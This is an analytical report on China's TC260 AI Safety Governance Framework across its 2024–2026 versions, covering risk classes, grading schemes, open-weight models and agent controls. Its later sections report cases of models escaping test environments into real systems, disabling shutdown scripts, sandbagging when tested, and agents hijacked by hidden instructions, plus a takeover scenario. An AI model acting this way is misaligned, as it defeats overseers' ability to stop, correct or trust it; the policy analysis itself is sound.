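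TC260 also tells developers not to train on sensitive data in fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The closing table pairs this instruction with improper training content and data leakage, but not with weapons misuse. TC260 may have been thinking mainly of secrets that a model could reveal, but excluding the data should also make a model less useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

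Of the three remedies, data selection happens before training, service limits apply when a provider offers the system, and tracing comes after a customer has it. Removing only the plainly sensitive training data leaves much that could help a weapon maker, because ordinary textbooks contain much of the same chemistry and biology. Service limits and tracing work best when the provider runs the model and can see how customers use it. They work much less well for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Version 1.0 promotes open-source release as a remedy for supply-chain risk and does not discuss how such release weakens service limits and tracing.

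The governance column adds little that is specific to weapons. For inherent risks, the governance measures vary by group, so that data risks, for example, lead to better rules on data security and personal information. All thirteen application risks share one set of five measures:

- grading and registering AI systems
- tracing AI services and labelling their output
- training AI safety specialists
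- public education, industry self-regulation and public supervision
- international cooperation

The Framework therefore lists the same governance measures for weapons misuse as for information cocoons. Its passage on grading includes stronger control of end use and requirements for particular users, which could help prevent weapons misuse. But the Framework contains no instruction for developers to test specifically whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

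Some of the other pairings are weaker. For the use of AI in cyberattacks, the table lists only a mechanism to protect the model from interference, which doesn't stop a customer from using a sound model to attack someone else. For accidents in areas such as transport and medicine, it lists only end-use tracing, the remedy meant for weapons of mass destruction. This pairing may be an error. The technical remedies for changed views on work and fertility are filters against discrimination and emergency controls in key sectors, which have little to do with the problem.

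AI Safety in China concluded that the technical measures largely lack provisions for frontier risks, the dangers posed by the most capable models. The closing table supports that judgement, although the instructions on weapons data and end use are partial exceptions. The measures for more familiar risks can also be vague. TC260's first countermeasure for opaque models is for developers to constantly improve explainability, which is a research goal. China Media Project described the document as a roadmap "or even a wishlist" for the industry.

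The closing guidelines for each audience are more practical in places. Developers should test models in isolated environments, write detailed reports and work on alignment (making a system's behaviour follow intended values). Service providers should monitor risks in real time and reserve the right to end a service when they detect misuse. General users should avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily and read service agreements carefully, though China Media Project doubts that many people anywhere read them closely.

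### Registration and emergency plans

Registration may be the most demanding of the governance measures. An AI system would have to be registered if its "computing and reasoning capacities" reached a certain threshold, or if an organisation used it in particular industries and sectors. TC260 would require registered systems to have safety protection throughout their life cycle, from design and training to use and maintenance.

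The two triggers would cover different systems. A capacity threshold could cover powerful general-purpose models regardless of how their users intended to use them. A sector rule could also cover much weaker systems that make decisions in sensitive settings, such as hospitals or power grids.

However, the proposal is only an outline. TC260 gives no figure for the threshold, doesn't explain how to measure reasoning capacity, and names no sectors. It also doesn't say which agency would keep the register or what would happen to a firm that failed to register. In the same passage, TC260 calls for testing AI systems according to their risk level, an idea from the Global AI Governance Initiative, but doesn't define any levels.

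Another governance measure calls for emergency plans and drills, continuous tracking of vulnerabilities, threats and incidents, and a quick response to incidents. It also calls for a mechanism to report and share that information with developers and service providers. Under the guidelines for each audience, service providers should promptly report incidents to the authorities, and developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. Government departments and infrastructure operators should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

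The Framework doesn't describe an emergency that these plans should prepare for, or specify who would take charge of one. Its closing table lists the emergency measure beside risks from AI systems, such as backdoors and insecure computing infrastructure, not beside weapons misuse or the use of AI in cyberattacks. This suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of conventional cybersecurity incidents, which would be natural for a cybersecurity committee. The measure is worded broadly enough to cover other disasters, but a firm relying on the table alone would not connect it with them.

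### No likelihoods, impacts or order of priority

Unlike a typical risk assessment, Version 1.0 does not give the likelihood of any risk, even in words such as "rare" or "probable", or estimate impact on a common scale, such as deaths or economic losses. It presents hallucinations, which were already common in 2024, in the same format as attempts by AI to seize control from humans, which TC260 places in the future.

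The order of the list doesn't solve the problem, because the entries follow the structure of the classes and groups. Weapons misuse comes after ordinary crime, and uncontrollable AI comes last. China Media Project calls the entry on uncontrollable AI the "final flourish" on a long list of more familiar risks. Its position probably doesn't mean that it is the least urgent risk or the most dramatic, though it could be read either way.

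The number of entries is also a poor guide to a concern's priority, because the same concern can appear several times. Discrimination comes up in four of the 26 entries, under algorithms, data annotation, online content and ethics, while ideological security appears by name in only one. Yet Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and discrimination as supplementary.

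The Framework's principles don't rank development against security. TC260 puts "equal emphasis on development and security", then prioritises the innovative development of AI, then makes preventing risks both the starting point and the ultimate goal. A company deciding whether to release a useful model or delay it for further tests could find support for either choice in these principles.

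## What did the 2025 and 2026 versions change?

Version 2.0 added a third class of risk, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment, and was the first version to cover the misuse of open-weight models. Version 3.0 keeps the three classes but adds groups for AI agents, for robots and other machines that AI controls, and for AI's effects on cybersecurity. Most of the 2026 additions reflect one technical change, which TC260 describes in the preface as a move from "answering questions" to "performing tasks".

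| Version | Classes of risk | Main additions | Guidelines arranged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Inherent, application | First list, with 26 risks | Type of actor |
| 2.0 (2025) | Inherent, application, derivative | Misuse of open-weight models; falling demand for labour; strain on energy and resources; a fuller passage on weapons knowledge; risk grades | Stage of the life cycle |
| 3.0 (2026) | Inherent, application, derivative | Agents; embodied AI; shock to cybersecurity; a framework for managing agent risk | Stage of the life cycle |

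Much of the 2024 list of risks remains. OhmyNews found that version 3.0 still includes ideological security, cognitive warfare and information cocoons. Foreign export controls still count as an inherent risk, and the list of things other governments might cut off now includes services as well as chips, software and tools. The text has grown from 27 pages in the official English version to about 80.

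### A class for wider effects

Version 3.0 explains the three classes by describing AI in three ways. As information technology, AI has defects in its models, data and computing systems, which cause the inherent risks. As a tool, it can be misused, which causes the application risks. As a technology that imitates and extends human intelligence, it affects social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and might escape human control. TC260 calls these last effects derivative risks, or "secondary" risks in some passages of the official English text.

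Version 2.0 added this third class. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the class's main subjects as job replacement, pressure on resources and energy, and ethical concerns such as the amplification of bias and threats to education and innovation. The new class suits social effects better than version 1.0's group of ethical risks did. A regulator can usually trace a fraud or a data leak to someone who misused a system, but widespread job losses could result from thousands of firms each using AI lawfully.

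Version 2.0 is much clearer about work than version 1.0, which referred to a change in "traditional views" on employment. Version 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, says "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished", and expects demand for "traditional labor" to fall significantly as a result. The Framework doesn't treat this as a reason to slow AI adoption. When version 2.0 came out, the government was pressing nearly every industry to use more AI, and so was promoting a change that its own experts had listed as a risk.

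Version 2.0 also warns that reliance on AI tools could erode people's "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". It addresses emotional dependence on systems that imitate human company, and the ethics of biology and genetics research as biological information becomes easier to get.

On resources, Geopolitechs mentions energy consumption and carbon emissions, and gives the electricity use of AI data centres as an example. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 also mentions carbon neutrality, one of several concerns it says are missing from comparable American documents. The derivative class includes electricity use, which companies can already measure, as well as the possibility that AI becomes self-aware, which nobody knows how to measure.

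### Open-weight models

Version 1.0 treated open-source release mainly as a remedy for supply-chain risk and did not address criminals who build on an open model. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. They attribute the new discussion to how quickly Chinese developers had been releasing these models.

The discussion covers both defects and deliberate misuse. When a developer releases a base model, other firms fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes) and build products on the result. A flaw in the base model can end up in all of those products, and may get worse in the process. According to version 2.0, open base models also make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", presumably because criminals can start from a capable system and only have to change how it behaves.

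Sheehan and Singer found only one countermeasure, stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from base models, and they consider it unsatisfying. It could help with defects, but it does very little about a criminal who retrains a model that had none.

Version 3.0 instead compares open and closed models in one entry on unreliable safety mechanisms. Users of an open model may remove, weaken or bypass its safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy at once. With a closed model, the company alone designs the safeguards. TC260 objects that these rules are opaque, that outsiders can hardly audit them and users can't adjust them, and that they often misidentify the context in which the model is being used.

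Both lists seem fair, though limited, but they also fit the interests of Chinese industry. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* notes that Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their parameters private. The comparison lets TC260 acknowledge a real weakness of the Chinese approach without conceding that the American one is safer. The weaknesses are not equal for misuse by criminals, because after release only the operator of a closed model can change its safeguards or cut off a customer.

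Version 3.0 may also set limits on users. In a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said that this version specifies what users must not do when downloading and using open-source models. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, replied that safeguards should tighten as the risk rises and loosen as it falls, and that this would not stifle innovation. Any such prohibition would have legal force only if a regulation or mandatory standard backed it.

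### Changes to the entries on data

The inherent class grew from 13 entries in version 1.0 to 17 in version 3.0, mostly because the data group grew from four to seven. One new entry concerns synthetic data, which AI systems generate and developers use for training. If developers don't filter it well, a model can drift from the real world, lose rare information and compound earlier errors. Outsiders may also be able to work out the original data from the synthetic data. Another new entry covers models that give inaccurate information about real people.

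Data poisoning now extends beyond training. Even if the training data was clean, an attacker can change a deployed model's answers by altering a document library, a web page or an agent's stored memories, without modifying the model itself.

### Weapons knowledge

Version 1.0 did not explain how AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 describes a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to these weapons and to missiles, meaning that dangerous knowledge reaches the wrong people. Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably acquire knowledge with both civilian and military uses during training.

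According to the passage, extremists and terrorists may be able to acquire such knowledge through "retrieval-augmented generation", a technique in which a system searches outside documents and uses what it finds to write an answer. The technique could make scattered technical material easier to find and understand.

The main countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer quote is to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. Version 2.0 improves on version 1.0 by connecting this instruction with weapons misuse. However, a system trained without such data could still find a dangerous document and explain it. To prevent that, the provider would have to restrict what the system can search or which questions it will answer.

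### AI agents

TC260 had already done some work on agents, which use software tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, before the 2026 version. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal guide for companies, draws on version 2.0 for its definition of an agent. TC260 had also published a 90-page report on agent safety, which identified 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and action, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Version 3.0 makes agents a separate group, listed first among the application risks.

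Wen explained the reason in the first part of his interview, reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In the earlier internet era, he said, people mostly carried conduct and information from the physical world into the virtual one. Now an agent's online actions can spill over into the physical world.

The table sets out the four entries in the group. The examples come from the Mondaq guide, not from the Framework.

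| Entry | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Someone steals or imitates an agent's credentials, or the agent has more access than it should | An administrator's agent keeps a login credential in memory, and an ordinary user gets it to create an unauthorised account |
| Reasoning and planning | The agent misunderstands its instructions or strays from the task, or an attacker changes its goal | Hidden instructions in an email or PDF lead a company's agent to send customer data outside |
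| Tool use | Attackers hijack or poison the tools that the agent calls, or falsify their responses | A fake email tool secretly copies messages to an attacker |
| Memory | The agent keeps things it shouldn't, or its memories become distorted, contaminated or stolen | Someone repeatedly feeds a travel agent false fares, and it later approves orders at the wrong price |

These are mostly extensions of familiar cybersecurity problems, and none of the examples requires an agent to have goals of its own. The result of an error has changed, though, because an agent with access to payments or company files can act on a false instruction before anyone reads it.

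Chinese authorities had recent security problems with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in mind. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reported that a national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw in the two weeks from 14 April 2026. Another government centre found many counterfeit OpenClaw add-ons containing malicious software. Version 3.0's entry on component security covers flaws in the skills and plug-ins that agents use.

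### How Appendix 2 would manage agents

Appendix 2 of version 3.0 is a risk management framework for agents, and by far the longest of the three appendices. OhmyNews describes four of its requirements:

- Each agent should have a unique identity.
- It should have only the permissions it needs for its work.
- A human should approve high-risk operations.
- When an organisation retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and shut down any processes still running.

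The Korean article compares this to personnel management, from hiring and delegation to approval and departure. It adds that China already has a document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, and that the appendix extends management to an agent's whole life cycle.

The controls would work together. Suppose a company uses an agent to answer customers' questions about orders. If each agent has a unique identity, the company can tell from its records which one looked up an order. If the agent can read orders but not issue refunds, an attacker who hijacks it can't use it to take money. If its job includes refunds, a manager has to approve large ones. When the company replaces the agent, nobody can use the old credentials.

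The four controls in the appendix are sensible, and companies should find them easier to adopt because they are familiar. Companies have long given ordinary software separate accounts and limited permissions without making the software responsible for anything. OhmyNews therefore reads too much into the appendix when it concludes that China has redefined agents as members of an organisation instead of tools.

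Human approval is probably the weakest of them. The Mondaq guide describes a finance assistant that recommends an urgent payment based on a forged invoice, and a manager who approves it because the explanation sounds convincing. The company loses the money even though it followed the procedure. Approval helps only if the person can check the facts independently and has time to do so. A company that runs hundreds of agents may find both difficult.

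### Robots and other embodied AI

Embodied AI means systems that sense and act in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot or a self-driving vehicle. Version 1.0 covered AI failures in transport and medicine under a general entry on economic and social security. Version 3.0 has four entries on how such a machine could cause harm.

The entry on perception covers sensor interference and false signals, as well as ordinary difficulties such as an obstructed view or a sudden change of light. The entry on physical execution concerns factories, surgery and transport, where a hallucination, a control error or a broken part can cause a wrong movement. TC260 lists injury to people, damage to the machine and disrupted production among the results.

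The entry on human interaction is about machines that provide care or company. People may mistake a humanlike machine for a person or become emotionally dependent on it, and the machine may manipulate them or violate their physical boundaries. It may also be unclear who is responsible when someone gets hurt.

The last entry covers machines that work in groups, as in warehouses, in drone swarms or on connected roads. A fault in one machine, a flaw in their shared protocol or a malicious device on the network could start a failure that spreads to the whole system. Testing a single robot might not reveal this risk, because it may arise only when many robots interact.

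### Cyberattack, from one entry to a group

Version 1.0 listed the abuse of AI for cyberattacks as one of 26 entries and mentioned it again under dual-use technology. In both places, the danger came from people using AI to attack others. Version 3.0 has a group of three entries on AI's "shock" to cybersecurity, one of which does not involve a human attacker.

The entry on the spread of attack capabilities is closest to the 2024 text. Attackers can now tell AI in ordinary language to carry out a complex operation, so they need much less skill. They may also build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on.

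In another entry, TC260 warns that conventional security software could suffer "structural failure". Such software relies heavily on fixed rules and samples of known attacks, while AI lets attackers automate their work and change tactics quickly. TC260 adds that the uneven development of AI will upset the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. The text names no countries, but this point resembles Chen Yixin's warning about American models.

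The remaining entry describes attacks that an agent starts by itself. An agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules to complete it, forms the intention to attack, and carries out the attack without instructions. TC260 says that in a serious case this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning. An agent could do this without being hostile if breaking into another system helped it reach its goal and nothing stopped it.

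Two boxes in version 3.0 give the evidence, without naming any model or company:

- Some models, trying to improve their test scores, exploited flaws to escape an isolated test environment and broke into real systems outside it.
- Some kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.
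- In research and tests, advanced models repeatedly completed simulated attacks of several steps, got past the limits of the test environment and connected to outside networks.

The boxes cite industry reports and research rather than the committee's own investigations. Several of the cases come from tests, which may make such behaviour more likely than it is in ordinary use. The break-ins are stronger evidence because they affected real systems. A large incident without warning has been forecast but has not yet happened.

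Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had raised the same concern two weeks earlier, on 1 September. Outlook India reported that Wang called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape test environments and attack real production systems. *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP report published by Gulf News, attributed a change in Beijing's view of AI's dangers to the hacking ability of leading models.

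The change affects which safeguards work. An AI company can guard against a human attacker by checking its customers, refusing suspicious requests and tracing misuse. Those steps help little when the customer has asked for something harmless. The company then has to limit what the agent can reach, isolate it and monitor what it does. TC260 says faulty reasoning can turn directly into a real attack when constraints on behaviour are weak, isolation is poor and monitoring is inadequate.

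The drafters rearranged the list to give cyberattack a separate group, and the preface mentions it first among the new dangers. This is better evidence of growing concern than an entry's position within a single version, though a separate group doesn't prove that officials rank cyberattack above other risks. The classes still overlap. Models that break out of tests appear among the inherent risks, as behaviour that departs from expectations, and among the application risks, as autonomous attacks.

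### Guidelines by stage

Version 2.0 replaced separate advice for each audience with advice for four stages: research and development, deployment, operation, and use. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures, including the ability to return to an earlier version during development, checks on outside tools before deployment, and activity logs during operation. Version 3.0 keeps the four stages.

SESEC expects the new arrangement to leave fewer gaps and to match how companies build AI products. This seems right for a firm that downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and then sells a service based on it. Under version 1.0, that firm would have had to combine the advice for developers with the advice for providers. It can now follow the advice stage by stage. But when several companies take part in a stage, the new arrangement doesn't identify which of them is responsible. Version 3.0's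 principles still call for clear duties for developers, providers and users.

Officials and experts involved in the work want safety measures to continue after a product's launch. According to CCTV's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which firms assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

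That system is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technical support centre, told CCTV that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. All three matter for open-weight models, whose weaknesses can spread to many other products.

Version 3.0 also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes. OhmyNews reports that this version sets entry criteria for different sectors and conditions for exemption from liability. These sandboxes are legal arrangements, unlike the isolated test environments from which some models escaped. To test a powerful agent safely, a company would also need an isolated test environment.

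### Shared principles on catastrophic risks

The opening principles of version 3.0 call for active study of "consensus guidelines" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. They list dangers to "human survival and development" among the risks that require prompt measures, and call for international agreement on preventing AI agents from acting out of control. TC260 names the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted, as a platform for cooperation.

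The commitment is to study guidelines rather than adopt them, and the sentence doesn't define a catastrophic risk or specify which governments should take part. The same paragraph calls the innovative development of AI the "first priority". A Chinese negotiator could cite the passage to support talks on catastrophic risks, but it would not oblige China to accept limits on its own models.

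## How does the Framework grade the seriousness of a risk?

Since version 2.0, the Framework has sorted AI risks into five grades, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on where an organisation uses AI, how capable the system is and how widely people use it. TC260 intends the grades for individual applications and wants sector regulators to adapt them. A draft national standard of July 2026 sets out a procedure for grading, but two careful people could follow it and still reach different grades.

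### Three factors and five grades

Version 1.0 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, as summarised in LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, but gave little further detail. Version 2.0 moved from grading systems to grading risks, according to SESEC, and named the factors and the grades. The official announcement, translated in GMT8 Press' *"Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" 2.0 released*, said only that the new version "researches and explores risk grading".

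TC260 kept the three factors in version 3.0. In plain terms, they are:

- Application scenario: the setting in which an organisation uses AI, and the purpose. The same language model could suggest recipes or doses of medicine.
- Level of intelligence: what the system can do, and how independently it acts.
- Scale of application: how widely people use the system. A fault in one clinic's software is easier to contain than the same fault in every hospital in a province.

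The Chinese list of factors ends with 等, a word that can mean "and so on", so graders may be free to consider other factors. They are then supposed to choose countermeasures that match the grade. CCTV reported that version 3.0 emphasizes this matching more than the earlier versions did.

SESEC translates the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. These names don't show where "considerable" ends and "major" begins. The best clue to the top grade in the Framework's principles is a list of risks that call for prompt action. The list runs from harm to the public's legal rights, through harm to the public interest and national security, to threats to human survival and development. It would be natural to reserve the top grade for the last two, but the principles don't link the list to the grades.

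The factors can also conflict. A homework chatbot may have a hundred million users and a surgical robot only ten, yet the robot can kill someone. The principle that introduces the factors doesn't give any of them extra weight. Appendix 1, which sets out the grading principles, is three pages long in Chinese, compared with nine for the appendix on agents. Sheehan and Singer described the grading system in version 2.0 as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

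### The draft standard of July 2026

TC260 published a fuller method on 15 July 2026, the date given by Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*. It is a draft national standard for developers and operators to use when they grade their own applications. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), the method works roughly like this:

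1. The company describes the application by its scenario (such as finance, healthcare or education), its task (such as content generation, decision support or autonomous control) and its intelligence, meaning its capability and autonomy.
2. It uses this description to identify the types of risk involved. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.
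3. It assesses how probable the risks are and how severe their effects would be.
4. It assigns one of five levels, following the "highest and strictest" applicable standard.

The last step combines these judgements into an overall level. On the most natural reading, that level is the highest one given to any single risk, so an application with a low information risk and a major physical risk is major overall. This stops a company from using low risks to offset a major one. But the rule ignores the number of risks, so an application with one major risk gets the same level as one with six.

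The draft also replaces scale with task among the factors that describe the application, while keeping scenario and intelligence. The company probably still considers scale when it assesses severity, since a fault that reaches more people usually does more harm. Adding task seems like an improvement because it separates a system that advises someone from a system that acts by itself.

The five domains look closer to the four groups of application risks in version 1.0 (cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics) than to the expanded risk list of version 2.0, which China Briefing says they mirror. The draft has no separate domain for inherent risks, so a company would presumably classify a flaw in a model by the harm it could cause.

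TC260 doesn't appear to have adopted the draft since July. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* lists it as in consultation and, like China Briefing, gives 13 September 2027 as the closing date. China Briefing takes the 14-month window as a sign that the committee expects many comments from industry. The year may be a mistake, since 13 September 2026 is exactly sixty days after publication. If 2027 is right, companies probably won't have a final standard before the end of that year.

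It is also unclear what a company would have to do differently at each level. The draft's stated purpose is to provide a method for classification and grading, so most of the duties will probably come from other rules. OhmyNews describes a chain from the Framework to national standards, then detailed rules for each sector, and finally grading within companies. The national standard for grading is still a draft, and TC260 only began recruiting drafters for some of the sector documents in July 2026.

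Even a voluntary grade could matter to a company before then. Wen Yuheng, the AI law scholar, said in the interview carried by 杭州网 that regulators can measure companies against the Framework. He also expects customers to put more trust in companies that follow it.

### An example from a hospital

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that sorts patients arriving at an emergency department by urgency, based on their symptoms and test results. One hospital uses it to advise a nurse, who decides the order. A network of 200 hospitals lets it reorder the queue by itself. The figures and grades below are invented for illustration.

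| Step | Advises a nurse in one hospital | Runs the queue in 200 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Emergency healthcare | Emergency healthcare |
| Task | Decision support | Autonomous control |
| Intelligence | Ranks patients but can't act on the ranking | Ranks patients and changes the queue |
| Patients a year | 50,000 | 10 million |
| Dangerous ranking errors, at 1 in 10,000 patients | 5 | 1,000 |
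| Errors that delay treatment | 1, if the nurse catches four of the five | 1,000 |
| Plausible grade for physical harm | Considerable | Major or extremely serious |

Both cases use the same model, with the same error rate. The grades differ because of the nurse and the number of patients, which is a good reason to grade applications instead of models.

The company then has to grade the other risks. For the single hospital, it might rate a leak of patient records as moderate and the theft of the agent's login credentials as considerable. The agent might also tend to underestimate heart attacks in women, because their symptoms can differ from those common in men. If the company rates that bias as major, the strictest-level rule makes the whole application major. If it rates the bias as considerable, the application stays at considerable, because no other risk is rated higher.

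Several of the other steps are just as uncertain. The nurse formally makes the decision, but a nurse with forty people waiting may accept nearly every ranking. The task would then be close to autonomous control, though a company that wants a lower grade has a reason to call it decision support.

Probability is also difficult, because before the agent has worked in a hospital, the company has only test results, perhaps from hospitals with different patients. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 in testing might turn out to be 1 in 1,000 in use. The probability also depends on how the company counts. A dangerous error is rare for any single patient in both settings, but across the network it happens almost three times a day.

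Graders could also disagree about severity. One might rate a delay that kills one patient as extremely serious, because death is the worst outcome for that person. Another might reserve the top grade for events that kill many people at once. The first approach would put a large share of medical software in the top grade, while the second could give a lower grade to a steady series of separate deaths.

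Sector rules could settle some of these questions. Lexiscn's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) summarises a draft guide to AI security in healthcare that TC260 published in June 2026. The draft keeps physicians as the decision-makers in medical practice. The automatic queue would probably conflict with this principle whatever its grade, and the hospital with the nurse might have to show that a doctor supervises the ranking.

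Shared examples would also make grades more consistent, probably more so than further definitions of "major" would. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CCTV that industry bodies could publish collections of AI safety cases for companies to consult. A hospital supplier could then compare its agent with similar products that others had already graded.

### Why the grades are not a national ranking

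A grade describes one application in one setting. It doesn't measure how worried the Chinese government is about a type of risk, such as bias or weapons misuse, or compare AI with floods or pandemics. The draft standard uses probability and severity, as national risk registers do, but companies apply them to their own products. China Briefing cites a count of more than 5,300 active AI companies in China, so thousands of companies could be making these judgements separately.

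Different regulators' grades may not be comparable. Version 2.0's governance measures included classification and grading by sector, as Geopolitechs notes, and Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters want regulators to adapt the system to their own fields. This is sensible because banks and hospitals face different risks. However, a health regulator might call one avoidable death "major" while a financial regulator uses the same word for a loss of a billion yuan. Such grades could not be used to compare how dangerous AI is in each sector.

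The grades are easy to misread because their names closely resemble the Emergency Response Law's four levels for disasters and accidents. In China Briefing's translation of the draft standard, the upper four grades are general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. A "major" grade means that an AI application might cause serious harm, not that an emergency has occurred.

Grading applications one at a time also misses harm that builds up across many of them. Version 2.0 warns that demand for traditional labour could fall significantly. Thousands of firms might each adopt a harmless office assistant, correctly grade it as low risk, and together put a large number of people out of work. The draft standard lists derivative risks, but no single firm can say much about the combined effect. A government would need to assess that at the national level.

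### Can the scheme grade a general-purpose model?

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no fixed application. A student may use it to write an essay, and a hospital may use it to sort patients. Of the Framework's three factors, only the level of intelligence is a property of the model itself. The other two depend on how people later use it.

Schemes that grade risk by use share this problem. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024) calls them "ladders" because they sort uses of AI into levels of risk and apply different governance at each level. It describes an earlier five-level ladder from Germany's Data Ethics Commission. The three middle levels generally allow the use of AI under increasingly strict requirements. The approach works well when someone can identify the use.

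A developer could try to get around the problem by grading its model for the most dangerous use it can foresee. But under the strictest-level rule, nearly every capable model would then be graded near the top, and the grade would no longer help distinguish one model from another. The developer could instead leave the grading to the companies that build products on the model. That would cover the hospital agent, but not a criminal who downloads an open-weight model, because the criminal would not grade it. It would also come too late for the break-ins described in version 3.0, which happened while developers were still testing their models.

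Some Chinese developers and researchers grade the model instead. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, released a framework for managing risks from the most advanced models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes that framework's "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. Both depend on measurements of what a model can do, so a developer can check them before anyone has chosen an application.

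The AI company DeepSeek has a three-level policy, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. If a model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek may release its weights. If the model matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the global frontier, the company must analyse it against red lines, reduce the risks and give explicit approval before release. To publish the weights, it must also test the model without its safeguards. If the model is at or beyond the global frontier, DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can show and record a sufficient margin of safety.

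DeepSeek's levels are easier to apply to a general-purpose model than the Framework's grades, and they lead to a definite decision about release. But they rate a model relative to its competitors, so a model could fall from the top level to the bottom within a year because rivals had improved, even though it could do just as much harm as before. The Shanghai approach avoids this problem if its red lines stay fixed.

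The Framework's grading is therefore useful for products built on a general-purpose model, but it can only partly grade the model itself. To grade the model fully, China would also need a capability test. Version 1.0 nearly proposed one when it called for registration above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, but it never set the threshold.

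## Does loss of control appear, and in what sense?

Every version of the Framework includes the possibility that AI will escape human control, which is the strong sense of the Chinese term *shikong* (失控, "loss of control"). The Framework also uses the term in a weak sense, for a system that malfunctions or acts outside its permitted limits. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Version 3.0 says that models already show some behaviour that the Framework had earlier placed in the future. Most of the practical measures still fit the weak sense better.

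### The last of 26 risks

Loss of control in the strong sense appears in one sentence of version 1.0, in the entry on AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". TC260 describes a risk that AI will acquire external resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans". TC260 doesn't say what the resources are (computing power and money seem likely) or how a system would get from one step to the next.

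The official English version says outright that "there is a risk" of all this. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes the passage as saying only that such a future "could not be ruled out". That claim is weaker, so a reader who wants to know how worried the drafters were in 2024 should probably not rely on the English version.

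Self-awareness is an odd item in the sequence. A program can copy itself or gather resources without being aware, and awareness alone wouldn't give it a reason to seek power. Including self-awareness makes the whole scenario look more speculative than some of its parts are.

The only technical measure the closing table lists for this risk is that AI systems used in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety or health should have efficient emergency controls. This measure applies to the places that use AI, but a system able to do what the entry describes would more likely appear first at the company that built it.

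Other instructions in version 1.0 seem more relevant, but the table doesn't connect them with the risk. Users in key sectors should make sure that AI products operate under human authorisation and "remain subject to human control". They should also record cases in which staff reject an AI decision and study why the two disagreed. A hospital could learn a lot from these records about when its system is wrong, but the instructions are for everyday supervision of systems that don't resist it.

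The weak sense appears separately, in the entry on economic and social security. That entry lists performance degradation, interruption and loss of control as problems that improper use or an outside attack can cause in AI used in finance, energy or self-driving cars. A car that stops responding to its driver after a cyberattack is out of control in this sense, even though it isn't trying to seize power.

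### A principle and an appendix in version 2.0

Version 2.0 moved the scenario to the new class of derivative risks and gave it a more dramatic heading, "Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control". The steps are nearly the same as in 2024, but Version 2.0 adds one at the beginning, in which AI may undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" before it acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control.

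A sudden leap matters for policy because developers and regulators might then have a system much more capable than the one they had tested. If AI improves gradually, they will probably see small failures before large ones and can correct their safeguards. TC260 doesn't say what would cause a leap, but recent experience may have suggested the idea. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the preface to version 2.0 called the previous year's breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including those in reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

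Version 2.0 also added a governing principle of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. The principle calls for strictly preventing uncontrolled risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity" and for keeping AI under human control at all times. Loss of control in the strong sense had been an item at the end of a list in 2024, but a year later preventing it was one of the aims of the whole document.

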